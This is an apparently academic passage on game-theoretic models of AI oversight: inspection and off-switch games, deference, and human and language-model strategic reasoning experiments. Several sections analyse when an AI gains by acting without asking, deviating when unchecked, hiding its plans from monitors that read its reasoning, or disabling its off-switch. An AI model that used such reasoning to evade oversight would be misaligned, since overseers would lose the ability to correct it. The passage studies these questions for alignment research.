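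The inspection game's only correlated equilibrium is its mixed equilibrium, in which both players put the chance of an unchecked deviation at 16%. Unchecked deviations would actually occur at that rate only if the players' shared prior were accurate. In the ask-and-oversee game, a common prior narrows the possible outcomes much less. For example, the players could ask and oversee on days when a shared calendar marks the work as sensitive, and play and trust on all other days. If half the days are marked, the average payoff is −0.35 and the harm goes uncorrected half the time, even if the calendar is unrelated to the real danger.

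### Several overseers

Real AI systems usually answer to more than one person. Suppose an AI's operator thinks it will ask with probability 90%, while its auditor thinks it will ask with probability 10%. A Nash equilibrium includes a single strategy for the AI, and these conflicting beliefs do not determine one.

The AI's conjecture also becomes more complicated, because it must cover combinations of what the two people do. If each of them pays attention half the time, at least one is watching 75% of the time when their attention is independent, as Nash equilibrium assumes, but 50% when they are attentive on the same days.

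For three or more players, Brandenburger and Aumann therefore need stronger premises: the players must have a common prior and their conjectures must be common knowledge, though payoffs and rationality still need only be mutually known. One of their examples shows that assuming everyone agrees about each player is not enough to extend the two-player theorem to more players. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) reports that later work obtained the result from somewhat weaker assumptions. Even so, a team of overseers would need to know a great deal about what each member expects from the AI and from the others.

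Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asks how players could arrive at matching beliefs. He assumes only that each player knows the others are rational and that the others' beliefs will turn out to be correct. He proves that these assumptions can contradict each other in games with any number of players.

In the inspection game, for example, suppose the AI knows that the human will correctly predict how often it deviates. If it deviates slightly less than 20% of the time, the human has no reason to check, and the AI earns almost 0.2 on average. If it deviates more than 20% of the time, the human checks and the AI loses. So the AI should deviate slightly less than 20% of the time. But an AI that expects no checks does best to deviate every time, so it cannot both use its knowledge of the human's accuracy and choose a best response to what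 it expects. The human has a similar problem. Checking slightly more than 20% of the time makes the AI comply, but the best response to a compliant AI is not to check.

Adding players does not necessarily remove the contradiction. Ismail extends the proof to larger groups by adding players who each have a strictly dominant strategy, and the contradiction between the original two remains. A colleague who logs every action whatever the others do would be such a player. The assumptions are consistent in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in games where every player has a strictly dominant strategy.

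They are also consistent in the ask-and-oversee game, where they give an encouraging result. If the AI knows that the human will predict its choice correctly, it expects −0.2 from asking and −0.5 from playing, so it asks. Asking is also the best response to the oversight it then expects. The human's reasoning leads to the same equilibrium. However, the AI reasons as though its choice determined what the human expects, even though the two choose simultaneously and the human's expectation already exists. Ismail's contradiction does not affect Brandenburger and Aumann's theorem, because the players in that theorem take each other's conjectures as given. The contradiction does cast doubt on the idea that players can deduce the right conjectures merely from knowing that everyone will be right.

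### Equilibrium without knowledge of the other's rationality

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, dispense with knowledge of the other player's rationality and conjectures. They start from judgments about which actions are plausible for each player, both in the full game and in every smaller game that results from removing some actions. They impose two conditions on these judgments:

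- Rationality: there is one belief about the opponent to which all of a player's plausible actions are best responses.
- Inheritance: when the players discard implausible actions, the plausible ones remain plausible.

In two-player games without certain ties in the payoffs, these conditions imply that the plausible actions are the ones players choose with positive probability in some Nash equilibrium. The requirement of a single belief is essential because, if each plausible action could have its own supporting belief, inheritance would imply only that the plausible actions are rationalizable.

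Suppose someone judges that in the ask-and-oversee game both asking and playing are plausible for the AI, but only overseeing is plausible for the human. Once trust is discarded as implausible, the human always oversees. Playing then earns −0.6 and asking earns −0.2, so playing is no longer a best response. Inheritance requires playing to remain plausible, so the judgment fails. Three judgments pass, corresponding to the game's three equilibria: only ask and oversee are plausible, only play and trust are, or every option is. Brandl and Brandt find the same thing in a similar coordination game, and regard the choice among its equilibria as a matter of convention.

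The inspection game has one equilibrium, so the only judgment that passes is that all four actions are plausible. But the result doesn't restrict how likely each action is, so an overseer could not use it to decide how many inspectors to hire.

Brandl and Brandt's main characterisation excludes the kind of ties found in the off-switch game. Their conditions still allow the judgment that the AI will act without asking and the human would stop everything if asked, because every human plan is a best response to an AI that acts without asking. Ruling this out still requires the extra assumption that the human will be rational when asked.

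Inheritance looks like a weaker premise than mutual knowledge of conjectures, but in Brandl and Brandt's interpretation it still requires the players to mutually understand that judgments of plausibility persist in this way. To coordinate on ask and oversee, an AI and its overseer would also have to make the same judgment. In some games, no judgments satisfy both conditions. Brandl and Brandt give an example with a unique Nash equilibrium, where one player has four actions and the other has three.

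### What deferring is worth

The argument for deference in the off-switch game avoids most of these demands. Let *U* be the value of the act to the human, which the AI does not know. A faultless human permits the act if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so deferring yields max(*U*, 0), meaning *U* or 0, whichever is larger. The AI's expected payoffs are:

- E[max(*U*, 0)] from deferring
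- E[*U*] from acting
- 0 from switching itself off

Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* and never below 0, deferring is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better than both if the act could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the decision-theory theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The AI learns from the human's decision whether *U* is positive or negative.

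As an eductive argument, this requires the AI to be rational, to share the human's payoffs, and to know that the human will judge the act correctly. The AI has already moved when the human decides, so the human only has to evaluate the act and needs no conjecture about the AI or view of its rationality. Unlike in the ask-and-oversee game, the players have no loop of expectations to resolve.

The argument depends heavily on the human's competence. If the human errs with probability *e*, good acts contribute 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 = 6 − 6*e* to the value of deferring, and bad acts that the human wrongly allows contribute 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = −4*e*. The sum is 6 − 10*e*, as given earlier, so deferring is better than acting only when *e* is below 0.4.

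This threshold equals the probability that the act is bad, and the match holds for other probabilities too. If the act is good with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and the stakes are still +10 and −10, deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting is worth 20*p* − 10. Deferring is better when *e* is below 1 − *p*. So the AI should defer if the human is less likely to be wrong than the AI would be if it went ahead. An AI that is 95% sure of its plan will defer only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time.

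The value of deferring also depends on which kind of error the human makes. If the human blocks a good act with probability *b* and misses a bad one with probability *m*, deferring is worth 6 − 6*b* − 4*m*. If the human catches every bad act, the AI still prefers to defer even when the human blocks almost two-thirds of the good ones.

The AI makes this comparison using its own estimate of the human's error rate. If the human errs 10% of the time but the AI believes the rate is 50%, it values deferring at 1 instead of 5, so it acts without deferring. The deduction therefore leads to deference only if the AI estimates the human's reliability accurately enough, and whether AI systems can do that is an empirical question.

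Designers might try to encourage deference by making the AI less sure of itself. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, however, the AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty loses more value when the AI has more actions to choose from. They also warn that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information in the game. If it had others, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

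### When the AI knows something the human does not

In the off-switch game, the perfectly rational human knows everything relevant to the AI's proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The AI and the human each receive some information that the other may lack, then play the game with a shared payoff. The human is still perfectly rational, and asking them does not itself reduce the payoff.

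In one of their examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the code it has received is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, but the human doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the shared payoff from running the code, and the payoff from not running it is 0.

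| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from saying yes, and refuses. A human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, and agrees. The result is 0 half the time and averages 2 the other half, so always asking has an expected value of 1.

Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking but asks about modern code, and the human answers as before. Legacy code earns +3 or −1, and modern code earns +5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the human stops it. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that every other pair of strategies has a lower average.

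The game has no equilibrium in which the AI always asks. The human's only best response to such an AI is to agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, so the human permits legacy code only where it fails. Asking about legacy code is then worth −0.5, while running it without asking is worth 1. The players need little sophistication to reach this outcome. The human can decide from the version number alone, without considering what a request implies, and an AI that foresees this will run legacy code without asking.

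This AI asks about the code that could crash the computer and acts without asking only when it risks losing 1. That doesn't show that it submits where it matters, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 would leave the players' reasoning unchanged. The AI would then act without asking despite an even chance of losing 1,000.

Garber and colleagues also identify when full deference remains optimal. If the human knows everything the AI knows, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the AI always defers, as in the original game. If the AI knows everything the human knows, there is one in which it never does. It would be natural to expect a steady progression between these extremes, with more deference as the human learns more. This turns out to be false. In a variant with three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the code is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and running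 it has these payoffs:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI's best strategy is always to ask, and the players average 1. If the human sees the full number, the AI's best strategy is to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always asking. The better-informed human can tell when the version is 1.0, the only one on which type B code is harmful. But they can use this knowledge fully only if every request is about type B, so the AI stops asking about type A.

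An AI that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer without loss. In the original example, if the AI could first tell the human which type of code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise from 1.75 to 2. But more limited communication can make an AI defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one additional message changes its optimal behaviour from always asking to almost never asking.

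These results are about optimal play, which can be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that computing the best pair of strategies is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. They also do not know how often games like their examples arise in practice. In such games, a rational AI that shares the human's payoff may act without asking, and a rational human would have no complaint if that payoff captured everything they cared about. If it left something out, the human could have reason to object but would have no chance to stop the AI when it acted without asking.

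## How well people and AI systems predict each other's reasoning

The eductive justification assumes that each player is rational, believes the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. Experiments can test these assumptions. Economists have run such experiments on people since the 1990s, often using games in which each further step of reasoning changes the best choice. Researchers now run similar games with language models as players, and with people playing against language models.

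### Measuring depth of reasoning

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Even if everyone picked 100, the target would be 67, so there is no reason to pick anything higher. If nobody goes above 67, the target cannot exceed 44, and if nobody goes above 44, it cannot exceed 30. Continued to the end, this reasoning leaves only 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. (The numbers it removes are only weakly dominated, so it assumes slightly more than common knowledge of rationality.)

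Most people choose much higher numbers. In Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, first-round guesses clustered near 37, as Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Economists usually explain such guesses with the level-k model. A level-0 player picks at random without thinking about the others, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, a level-3 player guesses 15, and guesses approach 0 at higher levels.

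A guess of 33 is ambiguous, however. It could come from someone who can't reason any further, or from someone who can but expects the others to guess 50. Its meaning also depends on the assumption that level-0 players average 50. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, avoided this assumption by using ring games. The players form a circle, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one neighbour's. One player has a dominant strategy. The next player along can predict that choice by believing that the first is rational, the player after that has to believe that the second believes this, and so on around the ring. If the dominant strategy changes, only players who reason far enough to reach it have a reason to change their own choice. Kneeland had each subject play eight games, and classified the subjects by how far their reasoning reached:

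| What the subject's choices showed | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| They are rational | 93% |
| They also believe that others are rational | 71% |
| They also believe that others believe this | 44% |
| They reason at least one step further | 22% |

### Choosing a best response

Kneeland's 93% suggests that nearly everyone can choose a best response when the game is simple. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports a somewhat lower rate among 72 students who played guessing games for money. In one task, the students saw all their opponents' choices and could use a calculator. In the nine-player version, 59 of them (82%) gave a best response.

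The students did much worse when they had to notice that one choice was always safe. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is weakly dominant. Each student played two such games. Only 16 chose 0 at least once, and 6 chose it both times. Permitting only good acts in the off-switch game is also weakly dominant, but the human's task is easier because they can wait for a request and judge that specific act.

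Language models can have relevant information and still fail to use it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on repeated two-player games, a form of poker and a game of hidden identities. They trained simple statistical decoders to recover facts such as an opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity. The decoders were more accurate than the models' own stated answers in four of five tests. But the models often chose badly given this information. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. However, a decoder only shows that the information is present in the model, which may not use it when choosing.

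Newer models performed better in Zhang and Sarkar (2026), *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one of its games, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the opponent gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and a level-2 player for 66. Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers from a well-known version of the game so that a memorised answer would be wrong. When told how far the opponent reasoned, the models almost always made choices that fitted the expectations they had written down.

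The difference may come from whether the models could reason in writing before they chose. Zhang and Sarkar allowed this where the models supported it, whereas Sobotka and colleagues, in the repeated games, asked for only the letter of the chosen action. The models also differ in age and strength, so the two experiments cannot separate these explanations.

### Believing that the other side is rational

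In Kneeland's data, 71% of subjects were rational and believed that others were too. For two people drawn independently from such a population, the chance that both met this standard would be about 50%.

People may expect deeper reasoning from an AI system than from each other. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's main comparison, each student played a three-player guessing game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models, and the share of students guessing 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize.

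The same people therefore reasoned further when they expected more of their opponents. This suggests that low guesses in ordinary experiments do not simply measure ability. But practice may explain part of the change, because every student faced the human opponents first. In one of the four sessions, the comparison game against humans was also the first task. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant.

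Language models also distinguish between human and AI opponents. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 50 times against each of three stated types of opponent: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI opponents than against humans. The median guess in this group was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Most of the other seven models were older or smaller. Whoever the opponent was, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 and GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed 0.

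Kim interprets this pattern as self-awareness and argues that the models rank themselves as the most rational players. But a model could also produce the pattern if it had learned from its training text that people stop after a step or two of reasoning and that computers calculate to the end. Only eight of the 21 models had a lower median guess against copies of themselves than against other AI models, although most of the rest already had a median of 0 against other AI models and could not go lower. Zhang and Sarkar have since tested newer models, but they varied how far the opponent reasoned and did not compare human opponents with AI ones.

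The four models could follow long chains of reasoning when told the opponent's level. Across opponents from level 0 to level 9, three of them made exactly the right choice in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exactly right in only 41% to 54% of trials, but within one level in at least 91%. Its individual steps were correct, but it tended to stop one step too soon.

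Some strategic behaviour in language models may still come from recognising a familiar type of game. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on a ten-round game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Contributing nothing is always best for the individual. People typically start by contributing about half of what they have and then give less, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not cut back in a round they were told was the last. Teo concludes that they responded to the general type of game without working through its rounds. But Qwen 2.5 is an old family, and Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models did turn uncooperative in the final round.

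### Knowing what the other side expects

The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment misjudged their AI opponents. Those who guessed 0 mostly did so because they expected the models to guess 0 too, but ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, because anyone who guessed below 50 won against two opponents at 50. In the ask-and-oversee game, a human who acted on an equally wrong forecast would lower the payoff.

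Kim's models were more accurate about people. In a large group, a guess of 20 is right if the average is 30. The students averaged 29 against each other, and Nagel's subjects averaged about 37. So the models forecast a group's play reasonably well, although a good forecast for a group may be a poor one for a particular overseer.

The models were much worse at inferring an opponent's reasoning from its past behaviour. Zhang and Sarkar tested this by replacing the description of the opponent with 30 of its past moves. Even with the most informative records, accuracy varied widely between games: 80% to 91% in the game of requests from 50 to 70, 10% to 18% in an auction where losers also pay, and below 3% in a bargaining game. The models did better when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 40% of the time when it mentioned this and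 19% of the time otherwise, but it mentioned it in only 6% of trials.

Extra steps of reasoning about an opponent don't help if the opponent stopped at an earlier step. *Not Yet* (2026) describes a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a budget among several contests, here 100 units among nine states. Human entries did better than language models' entries. The entries with the deepest reasoning did not do best, and the paper's explanation for the human advantage is that people's rules of thumb better matched what the other entrants did.

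### When a robot expects to be taught

In an assistance game, a robot tries to serve a goal that only the human knows. A "literal" human just pursues the goal, while a "pedagogic" human also chooses actions that will help the robot work out what the goal is. Equilibrium reasoning favours a robot that expects a pedagogic human, because a human who shares the robot's payoff has a reason to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) directly tested what happens when the robot is wrong about which kind of human it is working with.

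In their example, a robot watches a person walk in order to learn whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it raises the probability that grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it may be wrong if the person was in fact literal.

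A literal robot is one that responds best to a literal human, and a pedagogic robot is one that responds best to a teacher. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, one of the two possible mismatches between robot and human is never worse than the other.

1. With a teacher, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal robot, by definition.
2. With the literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a literal human, because teaching is meant to improve on literal behaviour.
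3. With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic robot, again by definition.

The second and third steps imply that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

They tested this on data from 60 people recruited online, who moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points. Participants were paid a bonus of two cents per point. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. Simulated robots then tried to infer from each person's path which colours were safe.

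As the proof implies, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulations with this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% while the literal robot's barely changed, but the fall was too small to explain the whole result.

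Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions more accurately did not help either. Milli and Dragan show that such a model can make the robot worse at inferring people's goals. Suppose some actions reveal the goal, while another is compatible with two goals. A model can become more accurate overall by predicting the revealing actions better, where the robot needs no help, while predicting the ambiguous one worse.

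These were simple simulated robots in a single task, but language models made a similar error in Zhang and Sarkar's 2026 results. When the past moves came from an opponent that did not reason about others at all, the models usually identified it correctly but then reasoned several steps beyond the simple best response. An overseer who approves requests out of habit would be such an opponent.

### Human text and readable reasoning

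AI systems and their overseers may be able to predict each other's reasoning better than two strangers in a laboratory can. Kim's results on human opponents suggest that training on human writing exposes a model to a great deal about what people expect. Overseers can often read a model's reasoning and run the same model many times before relying on it. Models may also be easier to predict because they vary less than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review by Teo, cites a 2025 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found less variety among language models than among people in a cobweb market.

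Each side does not always need to know the other's conjecture exactly, although Brandenburger and Aumann's theorem requires it. Rough estimates are enough for ask and oversee, as long as both estimates are above 20%.

But accurate knowledge can support play and trust just as well. A model might learn from human text that busy supervisors approve almost everything, and it might be right. An overseer who read its reasoning would then correctly expect it not to make a request.

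Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to a model's expectations. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' stated beliefs were usually less accurate than the information inside the models. Zhang and Sarkar found that models' actions closely matched their stated expectations, but they note earlier studies in which models acted on features of a problem that they never mentioned in their explanations.

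Readable reasoning could help more by changing the order of play. If the overseer reliably learns whether the AI is about to ask, and only then decides whether to oversee, the AI's choice determines the overseer's response, as in the off-switch game, and the AI does better to ask.

In the inspection game, the AI has a reason to hide its plans. If the human relies only on reading the AI's reasoning, the AI does better by complying only when reading exposes more than 20% of planned deviations in time. Ordinary checks have the same threshold, so reading helps to the extent that it takes less effort or is more reliable.

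### The depth each game needs

The off-switch game requires the least reasoning. The human must judge the AI's proposed act correctly when asked, and the AI must be rational and expect the human to judge correctly. Most of Kneeland's subjects reached the corresponding depths, and Zhang and Sarkar's models could usually go much further when told how the opponent reasons. But the AI also has to estimate the human's error rate, and none of these experiments measures how well it does that. Kim's models treated people as shallow strategic reasoners, but someone who guesses 33 in a guessing game may still be an excellent judge of whether to delete a file. An AI that inferred poor judgment from shallow strategic reasoning could overestimate people's errors and act without asking.

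Reasoning, however deep, is not enough by itself to solve the ask-and-oversee game. Suppose each side thinks that a level-0 version of the other would ask or oversee half the time. Since half is above the 20% threshold, the AI asks and the human oversees at every level from 1 up. If both start from 10% instead, the AI plays and the human trusts at every level. If the AI starts from 50% and the human from 10%, the AI asks and the human trusts at level 1, while the AI plays and the human oversees at level 2. Two players at the same level then fail to coordinate however far they reason. The outcome depends on where each side starts, which the experiments on depth do not establish. The evidence on coordination itself is discouraging, though old. Teo's review reports a study by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 and other models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games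 that require coordination.

In the inspection game, if each side thinks a level-0 opponent chooses at random, the higher levels behave as follows, and level 5 behaves the same way as level 1.

| Level | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Checks |
| 2 | Complies | Does not check |
| 3 | Deviates | Does not check |
| 4 | Deviates | Checks |

Typical guesses in the guessing game correspond to level 1 or 2. An AI that correctly placed its overseer at level 2 would reason to level 3 and deviate unchecked, and the human would lose 5. Better prediction by the AI would make the human worse off here.

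The mixed equilibrium would require each side to expect the other to deviate or check exactly 20% of the time. People do not reliably settle on such rates, even with practice. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 64 people play a different game whose only equilibrium was mixed, for two blocks of 100 rounds, with at most €0.10 at stake per round. Players in one role should have chosen a particular action a third of the time, but did so about 40% of the time in the first block and 39% in the second. Players in the other role strayed further from equilibrium, towards the action with the largest possible payoff. Another 76 people played against learning algorithms, which were not language models, and the difference between the roles persisted. People in the first role adjusted to how sophisticated the algorithm was, while those in the second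 showed little sign of doing so.

Errors of this size would matter in the inspection game. If the human checked 14% of the time instead of 20%, an AI that knew this would gain 0.3 on average from each deviation, so its best response would be to deviate every time.

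## What adaptation implies for oversight

Players who learn from experience need only a rule for adjusting to what has happened so far, and do not have to predict each other's reasoning. Some rules lead to equilibrium in some kinds of game, but nobody has found a practical rule that does so in every game. If a game has several equilibria, the rule and the starting point can determine which one the players reach.

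### Three learning rules

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player keeps count of the other's past actions, treats the frequencies as probabilities for the next round, and chooses a best response. Each player also needs an initial estimate, which works like a memory of imaginary earlier rounds. If a player starts as though the opponent had taken some action in *m* of *N* imaginary rounds, and the opponent then takes it in *k* of *n* real ones, the player's estimate is

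(*m* + *k*) / (*N* + *n*).

In gradient play, each player has a probability for each action and shifts it in whichever direction raises the expected payoff. Suppose that in the ask-and-oversee game the AI asks with probability *a* and the human oversees with probability *h*. Asking is then worth 0.5(*h* − 0.2) more than playing, so with a step size *s* the AI's rule is

new *a* = *a* + *s* × 0.5(*h* − 0.2),

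with *a* kept between 0 and 1. The human's rule is the same with *a* and *h* exchanged. Policy-gradient methods in machine learning apply this idea to a system that acts in many different situations, usually with estimates of the gradient from sampled outcomes.

Replicator dynamics come from biology. A strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how much more it earns than the average. In a population of AI systems of which a share *a* asks, this gives

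rate of change of *a* = *a*(1 − *a*) × 0.5(*h* − 0.2).

The equation differs from gradient play by the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which makes a rare strategy spread slowly even if it is much better, and stops an unused strategy from spreading at all. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains that the same equation describes the average behaviour of agents who copy more successful ones, and of agents who repeat actions that worked well.

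### What can settle

"Convergence" can mean that the players' actions stop changing, that their beliefs or mixed strategies approach fixed values, or only that their long-run averages do. The inspection game shows the difference. In fictitious play, the AI deviates when it estimates the chance of a check at below 20%, and the human checks when they estimate the chance of a deviation at above 20%. Suppose both estimates start at 50% and each starting estimate counts as much as one observed round. The table gives the estimates at the start of each run.

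| Rounds | AI | Human | AI's estimate of a check | Human's estimate of a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Complies | Checks | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3–12 | Complies | Does not check | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| 13–15 | Deviates | Does not check | 19.2% | 3.8% |
| 16 | Deviates | Checks | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| 17–22 | Complies | Checks | 20.6% | 26.5% |
| 23–47 | Complies | Does not check | 41.3% | 19.6% |
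| 48–54 | Deviates | Does not check | 19.8% | 9.4% |
| 55–56 | Deviates | Checks | 17.3% | 20.9% |
| 57–67 | Complies | Checks | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| 68–112 | Complies | Does not check | 33.1% | 19.9% |
| 113–124 | Deviates | Does not check | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| 125–128 | Deviates | Checks | 18.0% | 20.4% |

The estimates approach 20%, as in the mixed equilibrium, but the actions never settle. The players keep cycling through the same four combinations, in longer and longer runs. An unchecked deviation occurs in 22 of the first 128 rounds (17%), close to the 16% expected in equilibrium, but these rounds come in runs of 3, 7 and 12. An overseer who could absorb an occasional loss of 5 might not survive 12 in a row.

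Under gradient play, the mixed strategies themselves never settle. If the AI deviates 30% of the time and the human checks 20% of the time, the human starts to check more, the AI responds by deviating less, and the human then checks less. With very small steps, the two rates circle the equilibrium, each moving between 10% and 30%. Larger steps overshoot, and the rates spiral outward.

The average over each circle is still 20%. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) warns that averages can converge even when day-to-day play is periodic or chaotic. A proof about averages is therefore little help in predicting what an AI system will do on a particular day.

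### Games in which learning reaches equilibrium

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the action frequencies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. The inspection game is not zero-sum, but similar results cover two-player games in which one player has only two actions. Some newer algorithms make the strategies themselves converge in zero-sum games, not just their averages.

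Learning also leads to equilibrium in dominance-solvable games, where repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves each player with one. Suppose a regulator rewards checks in the inspection game, so that each check adds 0.1 to the human's payoff instead of subtracting 1. The human then does better by checking whatever the AI does, and so always checks. An AI that starts out expecting no checks, as if it had already seen ten rounds without one, deviates three times, gets caught each time, and complies from then on.

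The third class is potential games, in which the change in a single function equals any player's gain from changing their own strategy. The ask-and-oversee game is one, because the players' shared payoff is such a function. When one player makes a change that benefits them, the shared payoff rises by the same amount. It cannot rise forever, so improvements made one at a time must eventually stop, which happens only when neither player can gain by changing alone.

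*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends this reasoning to tasks with many steps, in which actions also affect what situation comes next. A policy specifies how a player acts in each situation. In a Markov potential game, any change to one player's policy alters that player's long-run reward and the potential by the same amount. All the players update their policies at once, each following the gradient of their own reward. Leonardos and colleagues prove in three steps that this process converges.

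1. The gradient of each player's reward with respect to their own policy equals the gradient of the potential, so the separate updates amount to a single climb up the potential.
2. The potential is bounded and smooth. If the steps are small enough, the climb must therefore reach a point that is nearly flat.
3. At a nearly flat point, no player can gain much by changing policy alone, so the policies form an approximate equilibrium.

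With exact gradients, the upper bound on the number of updates this requires grows as 1/ε², where ε is the most any player could still gain by changing policy, so halving ε quadruples the bound. If the players estimate gradients from samples and sometimes explore by acting at random, the bound grows as 1/ε⁶, and halving ε multiplies it by 64. Raising the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by at least 100,000. These are worst-case bounds, so real learning may be much faster.

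The potential has to exist for the whole task, not just for each situation separately. In one of Leonardos and colleagues' examples, one player earns 2 per step in the first of two situations and the other earns 2 per step in the second, whatever they do there. The situation changes whenever their choices differ. The players have no conflict within a situation, but each wants to spend more time in a different one, so one tries to match the other's choice while the other tries to avoid a match. An AI and its overseer could similarly have no conflict over any single decision and still compete over which decisions come up later.

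Overman and Bayati rely on this convergence theorem. They treat the potential structure as a requirement that designers would meet by setting the costs and penalties of asking and overseeing so that the theorem applies. One way to meet it is to give all players the same reward, which always makes the game a potential game.

### Why no simple rule works in every game

Lloyd Shapley found in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle without even the players' average frequencies of play settling. In a version of his example, an auditor and an AI each choose one of three sites arranged in a circle. The auditor earns 1 for choosing the AI's site, and the AI earns 1 for choosing the site one ahead of the auditor's. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both choose each site a third of the time.

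Suppose both are at site 1. The AI learns that the auditor is there and moves to site 2. The auditor eventually follows, the AI moves to site 3, and so on. A player moves only when the opponent's new site has overtaken the old one in the record, which takes longer as the record grows. Once the cycle is established, each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest run therefore always makes up almost a third of the record, which is enough to keep shifting the averages. In the inspection game the runs also lengthen, but they become a smaller share of the record over time.

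Even a game with two actions and one equilibrium can produce chaos. Wagner (2013), in *The Explanatory Relevance of Nash Equilibrium*, studies a population whose members all revise their choices at the same moment by imitating successful members. A parameter sets how strongly they favour higher payoffs. In his example, behaviour settles at the equilibrium when the parameter is 1, repeats every four rounds at 3.5, is chaotic at 5, and repeats every three rounds at 15. As in the cobweb market, behaviour fails to settle because members overreact. Wagner concedes that simultaneous revision is unrealistic in some settings, but the assumption would suit a software update that reaches every copy of an AI system at once.

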